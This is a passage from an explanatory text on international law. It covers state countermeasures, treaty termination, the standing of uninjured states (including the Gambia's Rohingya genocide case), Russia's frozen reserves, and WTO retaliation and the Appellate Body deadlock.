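Under Article 52(3), the injured state may not take countermeasures, and must suspend any it has taken, once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. Both conditions must hold, so the injured state may still use countermeasures during the case if the breach continues. If it needs protection before the ruling, it can ask the court or tribunal for a temporary order.

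During the Tehran hostage crisis, the United States maintained sanctions against Iran while suing it. Two judges thought the United States had thereby lost its right to a remedy. As Damrosch recounts, the other thirteen disagreed because the United States had acted in response to what it saw as grave violations by Iran.

A case before a standing court is pending as soon as a state files it, but an arbitration is pending only once the arbitrators are in place. That can take months, and until then the injured state may still take countermeasures. The rule against countermeasures during a pending case also does not protect a state that fails to take part in good faith. The Commission's examples are refusing to help set up the tribunal, staying away from the hearings, ignoring a temporary order and rejecting the final decision. A state that behaved as China did after the Philippines sued it could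 not rely on the pending case to block countermeasures.

A government that takes countermeasures cannot cite them to keep the dispute out of a court that has jurisdiction. After hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore in 1971, India stopped Pakistani aircraft from flying over its territory and told the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that it had suspended the treaties on which Pakistan's complaint depended. The International Court of Justice held in 1972 that a state cannot disable a jurisdiction clause by suspending the treaty that contains it. One purpose of such a clause may be to allow a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful.

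The same issue arose in the 2017 embargo on Qatar, when Saudi Arabia and its three partners closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, which may decide disputes about the main aviation treaty. The four governments argued that the closures were lawful countermeasures because Qatar had broken agreements about supporting terrorism and interfering in its neighbours' affairs. They said an aviation body could not judge that claim and so could not hear the case at all. The Council disagreed, and in July 2020 the International Court of Justice rejected their appeals. The Court held that a dispute about airspace stays within the Council's jurisdiction even if the respondent's defence concerns something else, and that the Council may consider the wider quarrel as far as necessary to decide the complaint.

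If the four embargoing states had won, any state could have escaped a specialised court by calling its conduct a countermeasure. But Qatar had gained only the right to a hearing. The governments ended the embargo by a political agreement in January 2021, and no judge ruled on whether the closure was lawful.

### Ending the treaty instead

A state that no longer trusts its partner may prefer to terminate the agreement. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Termination ends the obligations for the future, whereas a state that takes countermeasures remains bound by the treaty and must later resume performance. The wrongdoer still owes reparation for its breach after termination.

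After a material breach of a two-party treaty, the innocent party may suspend or end the treaty, wholly or partly. If the treaty has more than two parties, the others may do the same by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and the wrongdoer or among all the parties. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the wrongdoer. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as it can under a disarmament treaty, any party except the wrongdoer may suspend its own performance. No party may use Article 60 to set aside the protection of people under humanitarian treaties. A party to the Convention must normally also give three months' notice and, if another party objects, seek a peaceful settlement.

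An injured state can respond too early. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was terminating the dam treaty because Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty by building them, only by diverting the river that October. Hungary's termination was therefore premature, and the treaty remained in force even though both states had violated it.

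Article 60 works best when each party gives the other something it can withhold. If France bars an American airline, the United States can bar a French one, and France loses something it values. But suppose twenty countries around a sea agree not to dump toxic waste in it, and one does. If the other nineteen suspend the treaty and start dumping too, they poison their own beaches and release the offender from the promise they wanted it to keep. If just one of them dumped waste in response and called it a countermeasure, it would wrong the eighteen that had kept the treaty.

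The right to suspend still has some value under a treaty of this kind. No party has to stay disarmed while a rival secretly arms, and the prospect that everyone will leave may deter cheating. But parties that use the right give up the agreement. Parties that want to save it do better to keep complying and withhold something else the offender needs, such as market access, if the general rules or the treaty allow it.

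### Judging one's own cause

Few countermeasures have come before judges, and the governments that took them have often lost. Germany lost over Naulilaa, Czechoslovakia lost over the Danube, and Greece could not justify its objection to its neighbour's NATO membership, but the United States won in 1978. Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and disputes in which the injured state was plainly right may settle before a ruling. The cases do show that a government can be wrong about whether there was a breach, whether it is still going on, and how much it may do in return.

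India and Pakistan showed in 2025 how quickly such disputes can escalate. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India announced that it would hold the 1960 treaty on sharing the Indus rivers "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for terrorism. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian airlines, suspended trade and warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. India closed its airspace to Pakistani airlines on 30 April and struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, three days before a ceasefire. The attack and the long conflict over Kashmir contributed more to the fighting than the treaty dispute, but neither government's measures made the other back down.

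India did not present the suspension as a countermeasure, and it would have had trouble doing so. It would have had to show that Pakistan was legally responsible for the gunmen, and a state that cuts into its neighbour's share of a river faces the same objection Czechoslovakia did. An arbitral tribunal was already hearing a case under the treaty, in which India refused to take part. In June 2025 the tribunal held that it still had jurisdiction despite India's announcement, and India rejected that ruling as well. Pakistan is downstream, so it cannot respond by cutting India's share of the water.

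This inequality between strong and weak states is the oldest objection to self-help. Damrosch writes that during the Commission's long debates, some governments saw countermeasures as necessary for enforcement, while others thought strong states too often abused them against weak ones. Proportionality limits what a strong state may do, but it does not give a weak state the means to respond.

Economic pressure does not reliably work either. In a 2007 book that Damrosch calls the leading reference work, Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors counted at least partial success in about a third of 204 sanctions episodes. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed the forty successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Many of these episodes had nothing to do with a broken agreement, and their targets often faced demands far greater than letting an airline change planes. They are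 therefore little guide to whether modest pressure can secure a modest remedy, which is the purpose of the law of countermeasures.

The main reply to these objections is that the injured state usually has no alternative. The Commission treats countermeasures as a consequence of a system that does not guarantee injured states an impartial ruling. If adjudication is optional and self-help is forbidden, a state that refuses to be judged can keep whatever it gained by its breach. The arbitrators in the Air Services case said that banning countermeasures until a tribunal is ready to act might make governments less willing to accept arbitration. A state that had agreed to arbitrate would have to endure the breach without responding for as long as its opponent could delay the proceedings.

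Under the present rules, a state that wants to be safe from lawful countermeasures can stop its breach and let a court decide what it owes. That gives governments a reason to accept adjudication, though a weak one for a great power whose partners can do it little harm. States can also agree to give up self-help in exchange for something better, as members of the European Union have done among themselves. Members of the World Trade Organization must obtain authorisation before they retaliate. The arbitrators in the Air Services case accepted that countermeasures are no longer justified where institutions can ensure some degree of enforcement, but that the existence of a court is not enough by itself.

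## May states that were not injured act as well?

Some breaches injure no state in particular. Suppose a hundred countries have agreed to stop making a gas that destroys the ozone layer, and one government lets its factories keep making it. People everywhere are exposed to a little more ultraviolet radiation, but no country can show a loss of its own. Similarly, a government that breaks a promise not to torture may harm only its own citizens. If only injured states could respond, nobody could hold either government to its promise.

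A serious breach of a disarmament treaty injures every party, but under most other treaties that protect a common interest, the other parties can act only as uninjured states. The law lets them sue more readily than it lets them retaliate.

### How uninjured states gained the right to sue

In 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa over apartheid in South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a League of Nations mandate. The International Court of Justice split seven to seven in 1966, and its president, Percy Spender, used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The Court said the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the territory's inhabitants.

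Four years later, the Court took a different view in a case about Barcelona Traction, an electricity company that operated in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders after a Spanish court declared it bankrupt. The Court dismissed the claim because only Canada could complain of an injury to a Canadian company. But it distinguished duties owed to a particular state from those owed to the international community as a whole, such as the duty not to commit genocide, and said that all states have a legal interest in the latter. The remark did not affect the outcome of Belgium's claim, but many lawyers read it as an apology for the 1966 judgment.

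Article 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility lets an uninjured state invoke another state's responsibility for a breach. It may do so if both states belong to a group whose collective interest the obligation protects, or if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. The uninjured state may demand that the wrongdoer end the breach and give assurances that it will not repeat it. It may also demand reparation, but only for the injured state or the victims.

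The first clear test concerned Hissène Habré, the president of Chad from 1982 to 1990, who fled to Senegal after his overthrow. A Chadian inquiry blamed his government for about 40,000 deaths. Survivors filed complaints in Brussels, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. Senegal neither extradited him nor put him on trial. In 2009 Belgium sued Senegal under the Convention against Torture, which requires a state to extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory or submit the case for prosecution.

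None of the alleged victims was Belgian at the time of the crimes, so Belgium could not easily claim to be injured. In July 2012 the Court held that Belgium could sue without being injured, because each party to the convention has an interest in every other party's compliance. If the Court required a special interest, often no state could sue. The Court ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré. A new Senegalese government and the African Union set up a special court, which sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

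Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge, dissented. She thought that a state's interest in seeing others keep a treaty did not give it the right to take them to court. Her objection has some force, because governments that signed the convention in the 1980s may not have expected lawsuits from countries with no connection to a case. But a government that wants to avoid such lawsuits can usually reject the treaty's compromissory clause.

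### The Gambia's case for the Rohingya

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, from Rakhine State into Bangladesh. Bangladesh had the clearest grievance of any state, but its reservation to the Genocide Convention requires every party to a dispute to consent before the case can go to the Court. The Gambia, in West Africa, had made no such reservation. It sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

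Myanmar objected that the Gambia was acting for that organisation and had suffered no harm itself. The Court rejected both arguments in July 2022, with Xue again dissenting on standing. 20minutos' *CIJ escuchará caso de atrocidades contra los rohinya* reported that Joan Donoghue, then the Court's president, read out the conclusion that any party to the convention may invoke another party's responsibility, including by suing it.

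On 19 November 2026 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The dissenters mainly disputed how the majority had inferred an intent to destroy the group, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains.

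A claimant with no connection to the events has little evidence of its own. The Gambia relied heavily on UN investigators, witnesses and satellite images. Myanmar controlled much of the remaining evidence and did not cooperate, so the judges drew inferences more freely about matters only Myanmar could know. They still required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and left the burden of proof with the Gambia, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

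The judges also ordered Myanmar to make reparation to the Rohingya. This was the first time they had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not injured, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) points out. The Commission had admitted in 2001 that this part of Article 48 involved some "progressive development", meaning it went beyond existing law. Myanmar made the same point in its defence. The closest precedent was arguably a claim by the Netherlands in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration.

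Myanmar must let the Rohingya return safely, help reunite their families, and pay compensation where restitution is impossible. It has two years to report on what it has done, and the Court will deal with the amount of compensation later, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The judges refused the Gambia's most ambitious request, to order Myanmar to grant all Rohingya citizenship. EJIL: Talk! notes that they also dropped their usual presumption that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has condemned, because Myanmar continued to exclude the Rohingya and denied having harmed them.

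Myanmar would struggle to carry out the order even if it wanted to. Human Rights Watch reports that the Arakan Army, a rebel force that also persecutes the Rohingya, now controls most of Rakhine State. Regan reports in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that more than 1.2 million people live in the refugee camps in Bangladesh. The Gambia has no power over Myanmar's generals, and the Security Council can enforce the order only if China and Russia vote for it or abstain.

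Standing also does not create jurisdiction. In the East Timor case, the Court agreed with Portugal that peoples have a right to self-determination that all states must respect, but held that this did not remove the need for Indonesia's consent. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Myanmar had accepted the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause. It could not have brought the same case against China or, without American consent, against the United States.

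### What the Commission left open

Any state, injured or not, may use retorsion, such as refusing visas. The dispute is over third-party countermeasures, in which an uninjured state breaks an obligation it owes the wrongdoer, for instance by grounding the wrongdoer's airline in violation of an aviation treaty.

In 2000 a committee of the Commission drafted an article that would have allowed an uninjured state to take countermeasures at the request of an injured state, or on its own initiative against a serious breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community. Many governments objected. They feared that strong states would act as self-appointed police and bypass the Security Council, and that twenty separate responses, each proportionate by itself, could together ruin the target state. Supporters replied that the worst offences, such as a government's massacre of its own people,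 often leave no injured state to respond.

The disagreement came from older disputes about self-help. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, quote Brazil's delegate, who told a UN committee in 1992 that accepting countermeasures of any kind "meant denying the equality of States". Latin American governments remembered how often stronger countries had used weak or invented claims to justify intervention.

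James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who led the Commission's work, replaced the draft with what became Article 54. Under that article, the rules on countermeasures do not affect an uninjured state's right to take "lawful measures" to end a breach and obtain reparation for the victims. This avoids the question, because a countermeasure would be a lawful measure only if some other rule permitted it. In its commentary, the Commission found too little practice, by too few states, to establish a right, and left the matter to the law's further development.

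### Whether custom now allows it

Several scholars believe the law has since developed far enough to allow third-party countermeasures. Christian Tams (2005), Elena Katselli Proukaki (2010) and Martin Dawidowicz (2017) each wrote a book in which they found support for such measures in what states do. Philippa Webb reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 opinion for the European Parliament's research service and called the opposing view "rigid". Supporters can cite many examples. In 1986 the United States ended South African Airways' landing rights without the notice required by its aviation agreement with South Africa, and in 1998 EU members banned Yugoslav airlines over the repression in Kosovo.

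Non-Western governments have also acted. In November 2011, the Arab League agreed to cut off dealings with Syria's central bank because the government was attacking protesters.

It is hard to show that governments also believe the law permits this, because they seldom say so. Britain's aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required Britain to give a year's notice before stopping flights. When Britain banned them in 1998 without waiting, it said that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds". It did not claim a right to take countermeasures, although it could have.

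Dawidowicz accepts that express statements are rare and infers the belief from conduct. Alexandra Hofer, in *Third-party countermeasures*, argues that this inference fails for sanctions, using a test from the British international lawyer Maurice Mendelson. Under that test, if states behave in the same way for a long time, in a legal setting, and nobody objects, what they believe may not need to be proved. It does need to be proved if something else could explain their behaviour. Governments impose sanctions to weaken rivals, please voters or support allies, and they usually defend them as foreign policy.

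Many sanctions also break no obligation towards the target. These are retorsion, so they cannot be evidence of a right to do something otherwise unlawful. Hofer adds that the practice comes mainly from the United States and the EU, often followed by countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia, and that many other states dispute that unilateral sanctions are lawful. In March 2022, 141 states voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only a minority imposed sanctions. Hofer concludes that customary international law does not yet permit third-party countermeasures.

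Hofer's argument about evidence is stronger. Scholars cannot attribute a legal claim to governments that have avoided making it, especially when other governments object. Her test has a drawback, since states can keep the law uncertain for decades by staying silent when it suits them. But that uncertainty is a risk for a government that plans to break a treaty on behalf of other states, because a tribunal may later find that it had no right to do so.

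### Helping the injured state

An injured state may be too weak to take effective countermeasures and may ask its friends for help. Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five forms this can take. Suppose a large country's hackers have unlawfully disabled a small country's hospitals, and the small country wants to disrupt the computers they used. An ally could:

- run its own operation, timed to coincide with the small country's;
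- lend specialists who work under the small country's orders;
- carry out a single operation jointly with it;
- supply software or intelligence for an operation the small country runs;
- run the operation alone, at the small country's request and on its behalf.

If the ally has its own right to take countermeasures, for instance because the hackers also attacked its hospitals, all five forms are lawful. If it has no such right, lawfulness depends on the form. Jackson and Paddeu think the ally may plausibly supply assistance, although there are objections of principle. They find no legal basis for the last form, which they call "proxy countermeasures". The Commission considered much the same idea in 2000 and dropped it.

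Supporters of proxy countermeasures compare them to collective self-defence, in which a state may use force to help another that has suffered an armed attack. The UN Charter expressly allows collective self-defence, but it has no equivalent provision for lesser wrongs. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice said that if Nicaragua had wronged its neighbours by sending arms to rebels, only those neighbours, and not the United States, could take proportionate countermeasures.

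Some governments want to change this. Estonia and Costa Rica have both said that states may respond collectively to unlawful cyberattacks. In 2023, the EU also adopted a regulation that allows it to take countermeasures as a bloc when a foreign government uses economic pressure against a member. These positions would help small states most, because their own countermeasures may have little effect on a large state. However, a large state could also use them as a pretext to act against another state if it found a small state willing to ask for its help.

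### Russia's frozen reserves

The hardest test so far began on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the EU banned transactions with the reserves that Russia's central bank held in Europe. EU and G7 countries together froze about €300 billion, according to Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026). Most of this is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and other investors. It had €204 billion in frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026, including some that belong to private investors.

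Ukraine is the injured state, but it holds almost none of the frozen Russian assets. The governments that hold them were not attacked, so they must either argue that the freeze breaks no obligation to Russia or rely on a right to take third-party countermeasures. The EU imposed the freeze under its own sanctions law. In June 2024 the G7 leaders promised to maintain it until Russia ended the war and paid for the damage, which are the aims a countermeasure must have. But they cited their own legal systems and did not claim a right to take countermeasures.

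Russia's main objection is state immunity. Some lawyers answer that immunity only prevents courts from acting, so it does not cover a freeze by a government. Others think this would make immunity pointless, since a government could take assets that its courts may not touch. If immunity applies, the freeze is unlawful unless the law of countermeasures excuses it.

Confiscation would be harder to defend than a freeze, because countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. Under a freeze, Russia still owns its assets and could get them back. Supporters of confiscation reply that Russia owes Ukraine far more than €300 billion, so a transfer would only pay part of an existing debt. But Russia denies the debt, and no court or commission has yet fixed its amount.

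The EU has therefore taken only the profits. When a frozen bond matures, Euroclear receives cash that it cannot pay out to Russia, so it invests the cash and earns interest. It earned €3.6 billion this way in the first nine months of 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026). Since July 2024 Euroclear has paid about €8 billion of such profits to the EU for Ukraine. The European Commission says this money does not belong to Russia. Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026) reports that a Belgian legal source told the Russian state news agency TASS that, by this logic, the interest on a deposit would not belong to the account holder. The comparison is unfair if, as the EU argues, Euroclear had no duty to pay interest on the cash.

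In December 2025 the EU came close to using the capital itself. Until then all its members had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one of them could have released the assets. On 12 December the EU used an emergency economic power, which does not require unanimity, to prohibit the assets' return indefinitely. The European Commission also proposed a "reparations loan", in which Euroclear would lend the EU the cash it had built up and the EU would lend it on to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally keep its claim against Euroclear, so the Commission could say the assets had not been confiscated.

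Belgium feared that it would be left to repay Russia if a court disagreed or the sanctions ended. It asked the other members for uncapped guarantees, and they refused. On 19 December EU leaders instead agreed to borrow €90 billion on the financial markets for Ukraine, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay the loan.

Russia has since made the freeze expensive for Euroclear. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank about €200 billion in damages, and a higher court rejected Euroclear's final challenge on 22 October, according to Berliner Zeitung. European courts are unlikely to enforce that judgment, but Russia can pursue assets that Euroclear holds in Russia for other clients. Sanctions and Russian retaliation cost the company €260 million in lost income and direct costs in the first nine months of the year, much less than the interest it earned.

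The central bank also challenged the December regulation before the EU's courts in Luxembourg on 3 March, Banker reports. Those judges will look mainly at EU law and may not need to decide whether uninjured states can take countermeasures. The European Commission is again looking for ways to finance Ukraine. Officials told the Kyiv Independent that the assets would be on the Commission's list of options, but "at the bottom" (*Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions*, 2026).

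### Claims against an absent Russia

While governments argued over the money, they began to work out what Russia owes. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly recommended a register of the damage, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that Russia no longer belongs to, set one up in The Hague, and it opened in April 2024. People submit claims through a Ukrainian government app, and the register records them without deciding whether they are valid. It had received 86,000 claims by January 2026, all from individuals, according to Mayer Brown's *International Claims Commission To Be Established For Ukraine Reparations* (2026). It has since opened every category of claim, including environmental damage, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026).

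A separate International Claims Commission is meant to decide the claims and set the amounts. Thirty-five states and the EU signed a convention to create it in December 2025. The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. Ukraine's parliament approved ratification on 30 April 2026, according to *Compensation for Damage caused by the Russian Aggression* (Bereziuk, 2026). In late November, Ukraine's foreign minister said that the commission still needed thirteen more ratifications, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Special Tribunal on Russian aggression needs 6 more ratifications to launch*.

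Russia has not consented to any of this, but the members can still set up a body to examine evidence and calculate losses. However, a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, so Russia can treat the results as the opinion of its opponents. The Security Council backed the commission that assessed Kuwait's losses, and Iraq's oil revenue funded the compensation, but Russia would veto a similar arrangement.

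The plan's third part, a compensation fund, does not exist yet, so a family that lost its house to a missile may obtain an official decision that it is owed a certain sum and still have to wait for the money. Russia might pay into the fund under a peace agreement, or the governments that hold its reserves might hand them over and accept the legal risk. Those governments could also use their own taxpayers' money, but Russia would then escape the cost. Careful assessment still makes it harder for Russia to dismiss the total as invented, and gives Ukraine a figure to bargain with.

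Even the whole €300 billion would probably not cover Ukraine's recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 the World Bank, the UN, the European Commission and Ukraine's government estimated the cost at $524 billion over ten years, and the war has continued since then.

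## Can a treaty build in its own penalties?

States can write penalties for breach into a treaty. Each party consents to the penalties when it joins, so the others need no authority over that party to impose them. This can avoid legal doubts like those over Russia's reserves. The governments that froze them still cannot agree on which legal right they used. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a treaty's special rules on breach take precedence over the general ones.

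The World Trade Organization sends disputes to adjudicators and lets the winner raise trade barriers against a loser that does not comply. Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, refuse to trade certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, a penalty that does not rely on a court.

### Permission to retaliate

WTO members promise one another to limit tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers. Under the older trade agreement, the GATT of 1947, panels could rule on complaints, but a ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The members authorised retaliation only once in almost fifty years, when they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American wheat flour in 1952, but the Netherlands never used that permission.

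The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, in force since 1995, reversed the consensus rule. A complaining member must first seek talks, normally for 60 days, and can then request a panel of three independent people. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, must create the panel by the second meeting that considers the request, unless every member, including the complainant, agrees not to. The accused government can therefore block a request only once. In July 2026, the EU blocked Russia's request for a panel on the EU's carbon levy on imports (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). If the two sides cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's director-general to choose them.

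The members must adopt the panel's report within 60 days, unless they all agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. The loser then has a reasonable period to change its law, usually no more than 15 months. If it does nothing, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask to suspend some of its trade commitments to the loser. The members must allow this unless they all object.

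The retaliation must equal the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the loser disputes it. The winner should retaliate in the sector where it suffered the harm. If that is not practicable or effective, it may retaliate in another sector or, in serious cases, under another WTO agreement. In return, Article 23 forbids members to declare a violation or retaliate outside this procedure.

The threat of retaliation can lead even the largest economy to change its trade policy. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The EU prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports, choosing goods such as Florida citrus fruit from states that would matter in the next election. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and Bush lifted them the next month. He said they had achieved their purpose, but the timing suggests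 that the threat contributed.

A government that values its policy enough can bear the retaliation. From 1999 the United States charged extra duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year because the EU banned beef from hormone-treated cattle. The EU kept the ban, and ten years later it settled by letting in more hormone-free beef. WTO retaliation also normally covers only the harm that continues after the losing government's deadline to comply, so a government can break a rule for several years without penalty.

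Some small disputes remain unresolved for decades. In 2000 a panel found that American law let too many bars and shops play music without paying for it. The United States has since filed more than 240 status reports on the case. In May 2026 the EU responded to the latest one by saying it would like to resolve the matter as soon as possible, according to EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026).

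In *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, Spamann disputes the view, often expressed by lawyers, that equal retaliation restores the balance between the two countries. The retaliating country's own consumers pay more for imports, and the foreign exporters who lose sales usually had nothing to do with the breach. When retaliation works, it is because those exporters press their own government to comply.

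### Antigua and Brazil against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, complained to the WTO in 2003 that the United States was shutting out its online casinos, and it won. Antigua put its losses at $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put them at $500,000 at most. In December 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million a year (IP-Watch, 2014), an amount the American economy produced in about 46 seconds.

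Antigua could hardly have retaliated against American services without harming itself, so the arbitrators let it withhold protection from American intellectual property instead (IP-Watch, 2013). For example, it could have sold American films without paying the studios. Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, thought this option might give small countries more leverage but would be difficult and costly to use. Antigua obtained the final authorisation in January 2013.

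Antigua had still not used its right to retaliate in September 2017, when its ambassador told the WTO that its losses had passed $200 million. The United States had offered about $2 million, which Antigua rejected, according to IP-Watch (2017). American goods made up 58 per cent of Antigua's imports in 2007, and the islands depend on the United States for their security, so they had far more to lose from a quarrel than the American film industry did. The US trade representative's page *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the case as pending.

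In 2007 the United States also began to withdraw the promise it had broken, which was to open its gambling market. It said it had made the promise by mistake. WTO rules allow a member to do this if it compensates the others, and the United States reached settlements with the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua.

Brazil did much better in its cotton dispute with the United States. It complained in 2002 about American subsidies that lowered the world price, and it had won by 2005. The United States didn't change its subsidies enough, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate under a formula that came to $829 million for the following year. In March 2010 Brazil announced higher duties on about a hundred American products, to start in April, and prepared to suspend some American intellectual property rights.

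Days before the duties were due, the United States offered to reform its export credits and pay Brazil's cotton industry $147.3 million a year, less than a fifth of the authorised retaliation. American farmers kept most of their subsidies. In 2014 Brazil gave up its claim in return for a final payment of $300 million.

Brazil bought enough American goods and medicines to make its threat of retaliation credible, and it could carry out the threat at a tolerable cost. Antigua had neither advantage. The rule that retaliation must equal the harm further limits small economies, because their losses in dollars are usually small. A member also cannot retaliate on another's behalf. Benin and Chad, whose cotton farmers suffered from the same subsidies, joined Brazil's case only as third parties and gained no right to retaliate. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a winner transfer its right to another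 member, which would have allowed a small state to sell its right to a large one, but the members did not adopt the idea.

### Appeals to an empty court

The WTO's rules prevent a veto of rulings but not of judges' appointments. The Appellate Body should have seven judges, who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each case. The WTO's member governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block every candidate.

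The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017. It accuses the body of creating obligations that governments never accepted and of ignoring procedural limits. RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* lists the cotton ruling among those the United States resents. Some of the complaint is well founded, since the rules allow no appeal to take more than 90 days and many took longer. But the United States lost several important cases before the Appellate Body, and blocking appointments also protects it from losing more. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that President Biden did not reverse the policy.

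On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges on the WTO's Appellate Body ended. The remaining judge could not hear a case alone, and her term ended a year later.

A losing government can stop a case indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void". Under Article 16.4, the members may not adopt a panel's report until any appeal is complete, and they cannot authorise retaliation without an adopted report. Jorge Castro, the WTO's director of legal affairs, counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

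On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for the 95th time. It also appealed to that body, which has no members, against a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In April it repeated that WTO members had not addressed its fundamental concerns (USTR, 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*). It blocked appointments for the hundredth time on 25 September (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

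Other governments have responded by arranging a substitute for the missing judges. The WTO's rules let two members agree to arbitration, and in 2020 the EU, China and others promised to use it for appeals between them. By March 2026 this interim arrangement had 61 members, not including the United States, and had decided only two appeals. The director-general argued that its real success is the members' promise not to file appeals against one another that no judges are left to hear, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

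The EU also changed its own law. Since 2021 it may retaliate without the WTO's permission if it wins before a panel and the loser appeals to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. Article 23 appears to forbid this. The EU can answer that it is relying on the general law of countermeasures, under which a pending case does not protect a state that obstructs the tribunal in bad faith. In 2023 the EU consulted companies about using the law against Indonesia, which had made such an appeal over its ban on nickel ore exports. If many governments did this, each would again decide for itself when it may retaliate.

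The WTO's dispute system still partly works. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes and adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed. The parties settled eight other cases themselves. However, a government can now wait for a ruling and then decide whether to be bound by it, so its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do if it cared more about the outcome. In November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States cannot prevent the panel, but if it loses, it can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

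### Enforcement by exclusion

A treaty needs no appeal judges if its members can enforce it by refusing to cooperate with an offender. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that most international law works this way. They define outcasting as denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership, which requires no police. Medieval Iceland, which had courts but no king or police, enforced its law in a similar way.

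The postal treaties are a clear example of agreements with built-in penalties. From 1920, they let a country stop postal service with any country that refused to let foreign mail pass through. Each country wants its own letters to arrive abroad, so the threat of losing service gives it a reason to carry other countries' mail.

Hathaway and Shapiro think a treaty's penalties should depend on the problem it has to solve. Stopping mail or flights works when each state provides something the others want. A human rights or environmental treaty needs to attach some other benefit that members can withdraw, because copying the breach would only add to the harm. If withdrawing the benefit hurts the members themselves, they may shirk, so the treaty should oblige them to take part. If they would welcome the chance to withdraw it, as governments with protectionist voters often do, the treaty should require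 a ruling first. The WTO requires such a ruling, and Hathaway and Shapiro count its system as outcasting under court supervision.

If the injured states are too few to put enough pressure on the offender, other states have to join in. In 1992 the Security Council ordered all UN members to cut air links and arms sales to Libya, which was suspected of bombing two airliners. The victims' governments could not have isolated Libya so completely by themselves. Libya surrendered two suspects in 1999.

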